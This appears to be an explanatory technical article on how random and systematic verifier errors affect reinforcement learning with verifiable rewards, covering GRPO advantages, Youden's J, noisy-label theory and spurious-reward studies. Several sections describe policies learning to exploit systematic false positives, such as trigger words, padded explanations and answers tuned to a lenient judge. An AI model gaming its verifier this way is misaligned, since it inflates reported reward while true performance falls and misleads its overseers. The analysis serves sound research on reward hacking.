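# Systematic and random verifier error in reinforcement learning, and which false positives a policy learns to exploit

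## What makes a verifier's error random or systematic?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) further trains a language model that has already learned from text. The model attempts problems, an automatic check called the verifier marks each attempt right or wrong, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make attempts like the ones marked right more likely. Most open models that reason step by step through mathematics and code were trained with some form of RLVR. The verifier may compare a final answer with an answer key, run a program against tests, or check a formal proof. It may also be a second language model, called a judge, that reads the response and gives a verdict.

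Every verifier makes mistakes, but some only slow training, and the model ends up about as good as it would have with perfect marking. Others stall training or ruin the model, sometimes even when the initial error rate is very low. The difference depends largely on whether the mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn.

### From verdicts to updates

During training the model acts as a policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. For each prompt the trainer samples a group of responses, or rollouts, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, then compares each rollout with the others in its group:

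Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The result, Aᵢ, is the group-relative advantage. The optimizer makes rollout i more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Take a group of eight in which three answers are correct and five are wrong, and suppose the verifier gets all eight right. The mean is 3/8, or 0.375. For rewards of 0 and 1 the standard deviation has a simple form, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write as √(k(G − k))/G for k accepted answers out of G. Here that is √15/8, about 0.484. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.625/0.484 = +1.29 and each wrong one −0.375/0.484 = −0.77. A single mistake changes the numbers for the whole group:

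| Verdicts on 3 correct and 5 wrong answers | μ | σ | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One wrong answer accepted | 0.500 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| One correct answer refused | 0.250 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

When the verifier accepts a wrong answer, that answer's advantage rises from −0.77 to +1.00, the same as that of the three correct answers, whose own advantages fall. When it instead rejects a correct answer, that answer's advantage falls from +1.29 to −0.58, so training discourages it. The formula uses only the verifier's rewards, whether or not they are right. GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, as *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, notes (Gupta and Joshi, 2026).

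If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt produces no update. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates. Two common variants of GRPO, Dr. GRPO (which doesn't divide by σ) and DAPO (which discards unanimous groups), still compare each rollout with its group. A single verifier mistake therefore has a large effect on a prompt that the policy cannot yet solve. If the verifier rejects all eight wrong answers, there is no update, but if it accepts one, that answer receives an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven receive −0.38 each, so the prompt's only update reinforces a wrong answer.

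### False positives, false negatives and two kinds of reward

A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects. A checker that compares strings will reject 0.5 if the answer key has 1/2. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives a case that is harder to spot by eye, in which such a checker may reject 1/e² − 1/6 because the key has the equivalent expression (6 − e²)/6e².

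A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and every test list contains a positive number. A program that starts with 0 as the largest number so far passes all the tests but returns 0 for the list −3, −7. Any finite test suite would accept some wrong programs. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge this about the three tests per problem they use as the "error-free" verifier in their coding experiments.

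The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that it rejects. Both rates are measured on the responses of a particular policy, so they can change when the policy changes, even if the verifier stays the same.

Two averages describe how training is going. The oracle reward is the average reward that a perfect verifier would give, in other words the policy's true success rate. The verifier reward is the average that the actual verifier gives, and it is the one that training pushes up. The two rates connect them:

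verifier reward = (1 − FNR) × oracle reward + FPR × (1 − oracle reward)

With an oracle reward of 0.40, an FNR of 0.2 and an FPR of 0.1, the verifier reward is 0.32 + 0.06 = 0.38, close to the oracle reward because the two errors nearly cancel. If the policy then drifts until the verifier accepts 90% of its wrong answers, and its true success rate falls to 0.30, the verifier reward rises to 0.24 + 0.63 = 0.87. The training curve would then show reward more than doubling even though the model had become worse.

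The designer decides what counts as "correct." Gupta and Joshi note that if the designer wants valid reasoning as well as the right final answer, a right answer reached through faulty steps is also a false positive.

### The definition, and why it is too coarse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic verifier errors, a distinction Gupta and Joshi later adopted for their survey. An error is random if its probability depends on nothing about the prompt or response except whether the response is correct. It is systematic if its probability also depends on other features of the prompt or response, for instance because the verifier accepts any answer that is close to the right one or contains a certain keyword. The property of the response that causes a systematic error is called the trigger.

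The condition "once we know whether the response is truly correct" allows random error to have different rates for correct and wrong answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use synthetic noise that passes a wrong answer with probability 0.1 and fails a correct one with probability 0.2. This noise is random because every wrong answer has the same chance of passing and every correct one has the same chance of failing. The FPR and FNR therefore stay constant whatever the policy learns to write, whereas under systematic error they can rise or fall as the policy moves towards or away from a trigger.

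Verifiers in practical RLVR are typically deterministic rules, so the same response to the same prompt gets the same verdict every time. Taken literally, the definition then makes nearly every mistake by an ordinary answer checker systematic. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) comes close to this problem in its objection to experiments with random flips. The definition groups a misprint in an answer key with a judge that approves anything with a confident opening, although the two can have very different effects on what a policy learns. It helps to ask what stays the same across the verdicts in which an error recurs.

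### What the error stays attached to

Some verifier errors aren't tied to any feature of the response, because they are drawn at random on every call. Most injected noise works this way. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) sampled rollouts in groups of eight, ran each program's tests to get the true verdict, and then used an independent random draw to decide whether to flip it. A judge that samples its verdicts is partly random in the same way, since it can pass a response once and fail the identical text on the next call.

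Freshly drawn errors can still be correlated. Plesner and colleagues compared flipping a single test result, all the results of one rollout, one test's results across the whole group, and the whole group's results at once. In the last case, eight rollouts share one error. But errors are drawn again independently the next time the prompt comes up, and the researchers state that their controlled noise does not model persistent blind spots.

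An error may instead be specific to one exact response to one exact prompt. For example, a parser might fail on the arrangement of brackets in one solution. The same text will fail every time, but a slightly different one may pass. A policy can exploit such an error only by producing the same text again, which is rare when responses are sampled at random and are hundreds of words long.

A wrong entry in the answer key causes the same error every time its prompt is used. The verifier passes every rollout that reaches the wrong answer and fails every correct one. Zhu and Kang distinguish these annotation errors from faults in the checking function and consider them harder to fix, since an engineer can often repair a checking function. They had to correct 372 of the 600 questions they sampled from BIRD, a dataset for turning plain-language questions into database queries. A policy that meets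 such a prompt several times can memorise the wrong answer, which helps it only on that prompt.

There is some evidence that verifier errors within real groups tend to occur together. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, observed that earlier noise models had treated the errors as independent, and examined 24,998 groups of eight rollouts sampled from live models. Gupta and Joshi report that this study found a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures in the same group, whereas independent errors would give about 0. They add that part of the correlation may come from the difficulty of the prompt, which all eight rollouts share.

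Last, an error can depend on a feature of the response, regardless of the prompt. Egashira and colleagues built verifiers that accept every response containing the word "python", and others that accept every number within a set relative distance of the right answer. A policy that learns to exploit such an error on one problem can earn reward the same way on all the others. False negatives can also be systematic in this way. If a checker rejects one style of notation everywhere, training consistently pushes the policy away from that notation.

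The difference between these cases is one of degree. If one test suite omits the empty list, the error affects one prompt. If the person who wrote the suites never thought of empty lists, programs that ignore them are rewarded throughout the dataset. Errors in answer keys can also be isolated or follow a pattern. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two kinds of wrong answer key. One used random integers, which have nothing in common that a policy could learn. The other used the model's own wrong answers, which have in common that they are mistakes the policy already tends to make.

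### A checker that flips verdicts by a hash

A thought experiment shows where to draw the line between random and systematic error. A hash function turns a text into an arbitrary-looking number, and changing one comma gives an unrelated number. Suppose a verifier hashes the prompt and response together and accepts a wrong response whenever the hash falls in the lowest tenth of the range, but otherwise grades correctly.

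The prompt and the response fully determine this checker's errors, so they are systematic under the literal definition. But no property that a policy could learn (length, wording, notation, method, closeness to the truth) predicts which wrong responses will pass. The FPR is about 10% among wrong responses with any such property, so for training the error is random.

The error stays random only while the policy rarely produces the same text twice. If the checker hashes only the prompt and the final answer, without the reasoning, repeats become common because final answers are short. On some prompts the wrong answer 42 will then pass every time, and a policy that sees those prompts over several passes through the data can learn to give it. This small change to the code attaches the error to a prompt and its answer instead of a single text, much like a misprint in an answer key.

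Whether an error acts as random depends on the policy as well as the verifier, because it does so when no feature available to the policy predicts it. A policy may also make little use of an error with a clearly defined trigger. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that accepts any response whose length falls within a set interval. In most settings, the policy never learned to hit the interval reliably, and the false positive rate stayed below 0.3 throughout.

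The dangerous systematic false positives are the ones Gupta and Joshi call exploitable, meaning that the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, a judge that approves anything written in Latin has a systematic flaw, but a policy that never writes Latin can't exploit it.

### The average rate and the best-paid wrong answer

Two hypothetical verifiers accept every correct answer. The first also accepts wrong answers at random, 10% of the time. The second also accepts every response that contains a certain phrase, which 1% of wrong answers do, and rejects all other wrong answers. By the usual measure, the false positive rate (FPR), the second verifier is ten times better.

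The first verifier gives every kind of wrong answer an average reward of 0.1, so no kind is rewarded more than another. The second gives most wrong answers nothing, but it gives a reward of 1 to those containing the phrase, as much as to a correct answer. Using the phrase beats a real attempt by even more when the policy is not yet good at the task. If the policy solves a given problem 30% of the time when it tries, the random verifier gives a real attempt 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 on average and a throwaway answer 0.1, so the policy does better by trying. With the second verifier, a real attempt that leaves out the phrase gets 0.3 on average, and an answer with the phrase gets 1.

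In symbols, sort the wrong responses into patterns, with wₖ for the share of wrong responses that follow pattern k and aₖ for the verifier's acceptance rate on that pattern. Then

FPR = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

The FPR is the average of the acceptance rates aₖ, weighted by how often the policy currently produces each pattern. How much the policy can gain by changing its outputs depends on the largest aₖ among the patterns it can reach. A pattern the policy rarely produces can have an acceptance rate of 1 and still barely affect the FPR. Error is random when all the aₖ are equal, in which case the average equals the maximum.

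Under the verifier with the trigger, every false positive contains the same phrase, so their effects on the policy add up. The random verifier's false positives have nothing in common. One group pushes the policy towards a wrong answer with a long derivation, the next towards a wrong answer without one, and over many groups these effects largely cancel. This is true even though the random verifier affects more groups. On problems that the policy cannot solve at all, 57% of groups of eight will contain at least one false positive under the random verifier, against about 8% under the one with the trigger.

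*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tests this point outside mathematics and code. In the experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters is trained to explain access-control decisions by naming the features of a request that determined them. The rules are small enough for a program to compute the true reasons exactly, so every rollout has a graded true reward. One of the faulty verifiers gives credit for the true reasons a response names and doesn't penalize irrelevant ones. Before training, its scores differed from the true reward by 0.090 on average, compared with 0.156 for a verifier that randomly misreads 15% of the features as named or not named.

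The model still learned to pad its explanations when trained against the verifier that ignored irrelevant reasons. The number of features it named rose from 6.1 to 7.4, and the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.692, while the verifier's score ended at 0.974. Random misreadings weakened the learning signal but produced no such habit. Another verifier systematically confused certain related features, but this did no harm because it still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones. They summarise what gets exploited as "optimism about a behaviour the policy can reach". The direction of the damage replicated across their other models and set-ups, but its size did not.

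## Why does random error mostly slow learning?

Random errors shrink the difference in reward between correct and wrong answers, but correct answers still earn more on average unless the errors are very frequent. The false positive and false negative rates determine how much the difference shrinks.

Write r* for the true correctness of a response (1 or 0) and r for the reward that the verifier gives it. Under random error, every correct response passes with probability 1 − FNR and every wrong one with probability FPR. The gap between these two probabilities is Youden's J, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests:

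J = 1 − FNR − FPR

A perfect verifier has a J of 1 and a coin toss has a J of 0. J is negative if the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. Both acceptance probabilities then fit into one formula:

expected r = FPR + J × r*

For a wrong response, the second term is zero and the sum is FPR. For a correct response, the sum is FPR + J, which equals 1 − FNR. In effect, every response receives a constant reward of FPR, and correct responses receive an additional J.

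GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward. If a share s of the group is correct, the expected mean is FPR + J × s, and the flat payment cancels:

expected (r − μ) = J × (r* − s)

A perfect verifier would give r* − s, so random error multiplies the signal by J. In the earlier group of three correct and five wrong answers, J is 0.7 if the FPR is 0.1 and the FNR is 0.2. A perfect verifier would put the correct answers 0.625 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.375 below it. The noisy verifier puts them 0.4375 above and 0.2625 below on average. In any one group, the errors can still favor wrong answers over correct ones, but over many groups the policy moves in the right direction, only more slowly.

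Gupta and Joshi point out that the factor J is exact only before GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ. The division hardly matters in the group above, where σ is about 0.48 with or without the noise, but it matters on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem 2% of the time, the rewards have a σ of 0.14 with a perfect verifier and 0.32 with the noisy one, which accepts about 11% of all answers. The expected advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one is J/σ, which falls from 7.1 to 2.2. The noisy value is only 31% of the original, even though J is 0.7.

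### An equation for the share of wrong answers

*Rate or Fate?* builds a model of training on the ratio J/σ. Rad and colleagues treat each prompt as a choice among a limited number of recurring solution paths, some correct and some wrong, and follow the probability p that the policy gives a wrong answer. With one correct and one wrong path, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) enters once because the policy has to sample both kinds of answer before GRPO can compare them. It enters a second time because a probability near 0 or 1 barely moves when the network's underlying score shifts. Learning is therefore fastest on problems of middling difficulty.

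Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the policy learns. If J is exactly zero, the rewards don't push p in either direction. If J is below zero, p rises towards 1 and the policy loses whatever ability it had. When J is above zero, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". They estimate that a verifier with a J of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one.

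Their own equations imply a larger delay late in training. When the verifier never rejects a correct answer, p eventually shrinks as 1/t², where t is the number of steps. With any FNR above zero, it shrinks as 1/t, so cutting the remaining errors a hundredfold takes a hundred times as many steps instead of ten times as many. With a perfect verifier, rewards become nearly identical as the policy improves, so σ approaches zero and dividing by σ enlarges the correction for each remaining mistake. False negatives prevent this by keeping the rewards mixed.

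The model also covers prompts with many correct and many wrong paths. As long as J is positive, the correct path that was most probable at the start eventually displaces the other correct paths. The wrong paths lose probability overall, and what remains spreads evenly among them, so random error never concentrates it on one wrong answer.

These results assume that the error is random, so no trigger makes the verifier accept one wrong path more often than the others. They also assume that the groups are large enough for chance to average out, that each update is small, and that no penalty holds the policy near its starting point. The experiments hold the FPR and FNR fixed, but the equation also allows them to drift, and the current J then determines the current direction of learning. The policy must also sometimes produce a correct answer. If p is exactly 1, it never does, so the right-hand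 side is zero and learning cannot start, however accurate the verifier is.

### Experiments with known error rates

Rad and colleagues tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems and 594 validation problems, flipped the verdicts at chosen rates, and ran each setting five times. Before this training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

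| FPR | FNR | J | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The gains shrink roughly in proportion to J. At J = 0.7 the model made 73% of the clean gain. At J = 0.3 it made 40% when all the errors were false negatives and 23% when they were all false positives. J alone cannot explain the difference between those two results, but σ can explain some of it, because J/σ is larger with pure false negatives when a policy is mostly wrong.

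The evidence that the runs would eventually reach the same accuracy is weaker. Each run stopped after 1,410 steps, when accuracy was still rising in every setting with a positive J, and the researchers say they take no position on where the curves would have ended. The experiment shows slower learning, which is consistent with the runs eventually reaching the same accuracy but does not establish that they would.

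The run at J = −0.1 fell much faster than expected for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer responses that overrun the length limit. The training software gives truncated responses no reward, so correct work that runs too long counts as a failure, and the true J may have sunk further below zero as the run went on.

### Reversing whole questions

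Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, applied noise differently, reversing the verdicts on all four rollouts of randomly chosen questions so that correct answers failed and wrong answers passed. Under GRPO, this would flip the sign of every advantage in the group. If this happens to 40% of questions, 60% of updates point the right way and 40% the wrong way, which leaves a net signal of 0.2. This equals J when FPR and FNR are both 0.4.

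Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO (proximal policy optimization), in which a second network, the critic, predicts the expected reward that GRPO estimates from the group mean. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, started at about 5%. It peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and at 72.02% when rewards were reversed on 40% of questions. With 50% reversed, J is zero and the model did not learn. Lv and colleagues describe this as a collapse, but Gupta and Joshi read it as the failure to learn that the theory predicts.

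Qwen-2.5-3B also came close to its clean result at 40%, though noticeably more slowly. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was already far behind the Qwen models with clean rewards, and its MATH-500 accuracy dropped to zero with 30% of questions reversed, even though J was still 0.4.

In theory, a J of 0.2 should make learning about five times slower, yet the 7B model made 95% of the clean gain within the first 150 steps. Lv and colleagues suspected that rewarding responses with wrong answers did some good because many still contained useful reasoning. They tested this by replacing the answer check with a reward of 0.025 for each of 40 phrases, such as "we know that" and "let me check", and a penalty for repetition. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, reaching 92% of the clean gain, then declined because the model kept reconsidering its work until it hit the length limit without giving an answer.

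This second experiment weakens the first as evidence about noisy verifiers. If a reward that ignores the answer raises this model's accuracy to 70%, then most of the improvement from 5% requires no information about correctness, and a verifier that is wrong on 40% of questions can do little damage. The first result therefore reflects what Qwen-2.5-7B had learned before training more than how well PPO filters noise.

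Lv and colleagues also argue that reversing rewards for single rollouts would have been a milder test than reversing them for whole questions, because it only makes reward sparser. But in Plesner and colleagues' coding runs, errors on single rollouts did more harm than errors shared by a whole group.

In a further experiment, they trained policies on open-ended requests, using learned reward models that score how helpful a response is. They compared three reward models, which picked the better of two responses 85%, 75% and 65% of the time. The policy trained with the most accurate model beat the policy trained with the middle one by only 4 points in net wins, but it beat the policy trained with the least accurate by about 25. The least accurate model's scores were also bunched around 0.5, with about a third of the variance of the most accurate model's scores, and the researchers could not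 separate the effect of lower accuracy from that of lower variance. The errors were not strictly random either, because a learned reward model misjudges some kinds of response more than others.

### When a delay becomes a loss

A slower run must train for longer to reach the same accuracy. Most runs stop after a fixed number of steps or passes through the data, so slower learning leaves them with a lower score. In the Python experiments, a J of 0.3 lowered the score at the final step by 4.8 to 6.2 points, though the gap might have changed with more training.

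More steps do not help if the training objective includes a KL penalty. This term, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. In the equation of Rad and colleagues, the penalty pulls p back towards the reference model's own share of wrong answers, p_ref. The policy comes to rest where the two forces balance. For one correct and one wrong path, this happens when

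β × [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p_ref/(1 − p_ref))] = −η × (J/σ) × p(1 − p)

where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the reference model is wrong half the time and η is ten times β. With a perfect verifier the policy comes to rest at about 7% wrong answers. If the verifier flips 30% of its verdicts at random, so that J is 0.4, the resting point is about 21%. The noisy run never closes the gap, because noise weakens the pull of the reward while the pull of the penalty stays the same. With a J of zero the policy stays at p_ref, and with a negative J the penalty stops it short of total failure.

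Gupta and Joshi use this resting point to explain the losses reported in *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri and colleagues, 2026). Random flips lowered scores there by 0.2 to 30.7 points, in runs with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data.

Small groups add a different difficulty. In the earlier problem, which the policy solves 2% of the time, the FPR is 0.1 and the FNR is 0.2. A group of eight then contains on average 0.13 correct answers that pass and 0.78 wrong ones that pass, so the verifier rewards about six wrong answers for every correct one. Correct answers still become more common in the long run, because each is eight times as likely to pass as a wrong one. Over a short stretch, though, the policy changes mostly at random. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population. The fluctuations shrink with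 the square root of the group size, so a signal half as strong needs about four times as many rollouts to be equally clear. In the meantime, a rare correct method can by chance become so improbable that the policy stops sampling it.

Weak models face all of these problems at once, because they seldom produce the correct answers that training favours when J is positive. The training method may also have contributed to the collapse of Llama-3.1-8B. When every rollout for a question is wrong and the verifier reverses all the verdicts, GRPO makes no update because the rewards are equal. PPO instead compares the rewards with the critic's prediction, so it reinforces all the wrong answers. A model that fails most questions would often produce such batches. Lv and colleagues attributed the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning and did not test other causes.

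### Random rewards that raised test scores

One well-known result seems to contradict the theory. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, by giving every response a 50% chance of a reward of 1, whatever it contained. FPR and FNR were both 0.5 and J was zero, so the rewards carried no information. After 300 steps of GRPO, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards.

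Reward probabilities of 0.001, 0.3 and 0.7 gave similar improvements at different speeds. Only a probability of zero, which makes all rewards equal, left the model unchanged. Another run is even harder to reconcile with the theory. The researchers selected questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded only the responses that gave this answer. No correct response was rewarded, so J was negative, but accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 24.1 points.

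The effect did not carry over to other model families. Llama 3 models and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly did not improve or got worse under the uninformative rewards. Even among the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, Shao and colleagues report clear gains only from the non-random rewards. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gains in Qwen2.5-Math.

Shao and colleagues left the mechanism open in their first version, but in the 2026 revision they attribute the gains to clipping, a safeguard that GRPO inherits from PPO. Clipping stops an update from reinforcing a token (a word or piece of a word) further once its probability has risen by a set proportion, often 20%, and from suppressing it further once its probability has fallen by that much. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches its upper limit at 0.012. A token with a probability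 of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can't reach because probabilities can't exceed 1, so only the lower limit affects it. Random rewards push each token up and down equally often, but clipping blocks some of the downward pushes on probable tokens without blocking the upward ones, so over many steps the policy does more of what it already tended to do.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such tendency is to reason by writing Python code, which the model cannot run. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Prompts and rewards designed to elicit code also raised accuracy, which is evidence that writing code improves accuracy. But the shift to code cannot explain the whole gain, from 49.4% to 70.8%. If accuracy with and without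 code had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised the total only to 60.9%, so accuracy must also have improved within at least one of the two groups.

The clipping account is compatible with the equation of Rad and colleagues. They found that when updates are small, clipping leaves the main term unchanged and adds only a much smaller correction. This correction has little effect when J is well above zero, but when J is zero the main term vanishes, and even a small bias can determine which way the policy moves.

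A second explanation is contamination, meaning that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem's text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On a new benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the developers of Qwen2.5-Math also acknowledge possible contamination, because the training and validation sets of MATH closely resemble each other.

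The results of Shao and colleagues on AIME, an annual American mathematics competition, fit this explanation. Random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 problems, which postdate the training data of every model in the study, rewards other than the correct ones changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Contamination alone does not explain why random rewards would make a model produce memorised answers more often. Clipping may also be needed, since a policy whose outputs become less varied will also repeat a partly memorised answer more reliably.

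Chen and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this combination and found it insufficient. Clipping under random rewards lowered the policy's entropy, making its outputs more predictable, but lower entropy did not improve accuracy on its own. They explain the gains with a model of the mismatch between rewards and correctness, which also covers benchmarks without contamination. Gupta and Joshi summarise their position as one about model strength, in which the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal and sufficiently strong models outside the Qwen family can also gain. Small models gained less in Shao and colleagues' experiments, which is consistent with this view. However, strength is hard to isolate because a model that is strong in mathematics has usually been trained on more of it, including old competition problems.

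*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) varied the starting model and the prompt separately. Two versions of OLMo 2 trained on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other, so the difference must have come from the models. In another test, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens. For both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy after training differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem preceded the tokens. Memorised training questions cannot explain this difference, because the prompts contained no real problem, although the models may still have memorised the problems in the final test. The researchers conclude that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

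Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. All three explanations attribute the improvement to the policy or the optimizer, since random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. The explanations are therefore consistent with the derivation of J, but they imply that a rising test score is poor evidence that a verifier is good enough. A run with random rewards on the same model and benchmark gives a baseline to subtract. In the Python experiments of Rad and colleagues, that baseline was 0.6 points, compared with a gain of 8.0 with clean rewards, so nearly all of the improvement depended on the verdicts. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the baseline was 21.4 points out of 29.1, which leaves fewer than 8 points to distinguish a good verifier from a useless one.

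## What does the theory of noisy labels predict, and where does it stop applying?

In supervised learning, a program learns a rule from examples that people have already labelled, such as emails marked as spam or not spam. Some of the labels are usually wrong, and since the 1980s theorists have worked out how many wrong labels a learner can tolerate and how to correct for them. Much of this theory applies to verifier rewards, because a verifier's verdict is a kind of label. But the theory assumes that the learner has no influence over the examples it receives, whereas a policy writes the responses that the verifier grades.

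### How much label noise a learner can survive

In the simplest noise model, every label flips with the same probability η, which is below one half. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, proved that a learner choosing among a finite set of rules can still get as close to the true rule as it likes. It only has to pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. A rule that is wrong on a share e of the inputs disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate

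η + (1 − 2η) × e

The true rule therefore still has the lowest rate, but noise shrinks the differences between rules by a factor of 1 − 2η, which is J when FPR and FNR are equal. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many examples, so the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². If noise flips 40% of the labels, about 25 times as many examples are needed as with clean labels.

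Counting disagreements can fail when the two kinds of error have different rates. Suppose the labels say whether answers are correct, with an FPR of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.1. J is 0.3, so the labels carry some information, but most wrong answers have the label "correct". If most of the answers are wrong, the learner finds fewer disagreements by calling every answer correct than by using the true rule. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, fixed this by changing the loss, the penalty for bad predictions that training minimises. Write L(correct) and L(wrong) for the penalty that a prediction would receive under each label. The corrected penalties are

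if the label is "correct": [(1 − FPR) × L(correct) − FNR × L(wrong)] / J

if the label is "wrong": [(1 − FNR) × L(wrong) − FPR × L(correct)] / J

For example, the FPR might be 0.1 and the FNR 0.2, and a prediction that leans towards "correct" might have L(correct) = 0.2 and L(wrong) = 1.6. The corrected penalties for the labels "correct" and "wrong" are then (0.18 − 0.32)/0.7 = −0.2 and (1.28 − 0.02)/0.7 = 1.8, respectively. A truly correct answer is labelled "correct" 80% of the time, so its average penalty is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.2. The average for a truly wrong answer is 0.1 × (−0.2) + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.6, so both averages match the clean penalties. With enough data, a learner that knows the two error rates can therefore recover the clean result without finding out which labels are wrong.

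Real errors are rarely spread evenly across inputs. The Massart noise model lets the flip probability vary from input to input, as long as it stays below a cap that is less than one half. The most probable label is then still the right one for every input, so the best rule doesn't change. But the simple correction no longer works, because it needs the error rate at each input, which nobody knows.

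Without the cap, most labels for some inputs may be wrong, and more data won't help. For example, a verifier that approves every answer with a confident opening gives the same verdicts as a perfect verifier for a task in which a confident opening makes an answer correct, so a learner trained only on the verdicts cannot distinguish the two. Deterministic checkers that make mistakes have this problem, unless the mistakes look random to the learner, as they did with the hash function earlier.

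The harshest standard model, which Kearns and Li (1993) analysed in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, lets an adversary replace a share β of the examples with inputs and labels of its choice. Suppose two candidate rules disagree only on a set of inputs that makes up a share ε of the data. Genuine examples from that set make up (1 − β) × ε of what the learner sees. If β equals that share, which happens when β = ε/(1 + ε), the adversary can add the same inputs with the opposite labels, and the learner cannot tell from the data which rule is true. A learner that must be right 99% of the time can therefore tolerate no more than about 1% malicious examples, though it could tolerate 40% random label flips.

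Neural networks later showed a similar tolerance for random flips. Rolnick and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled copies of each clean example of a handwritten digit, and their networks still classified over 90% of the test digits correctly. With ten possible digits, each image has on average 11 correct labels and 10 of each wrong one. The correct label is still slightly more common than any other, so a network can average out the random errors. But Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, found that with enough passes over the same photographs, networks could also memorise completely random labels almost perfectly.

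### Corrected rewards

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, brought the corrected loss into reinforcement learning. They describe the noise with a confusion matrix C, a table of the probabilities that each true reward level appears as each observed level. Multiplying the inverse of this matrix by the list of true reward levels gives a surrogate reward for each observed level. For rewards of 0 and 1, the surrogates are

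accepted: (1 − FPR)/J

rejected: −FPR/J

With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, an accepted response counts as 9/7 and a rejected one as −1/7. A correct response then gets 0.8 × 9/7 − 0.2 × 1/7 = 1 on average, and a wrong one gets 0.1 × 9/7 − 0.9 × 1/7 = 0.

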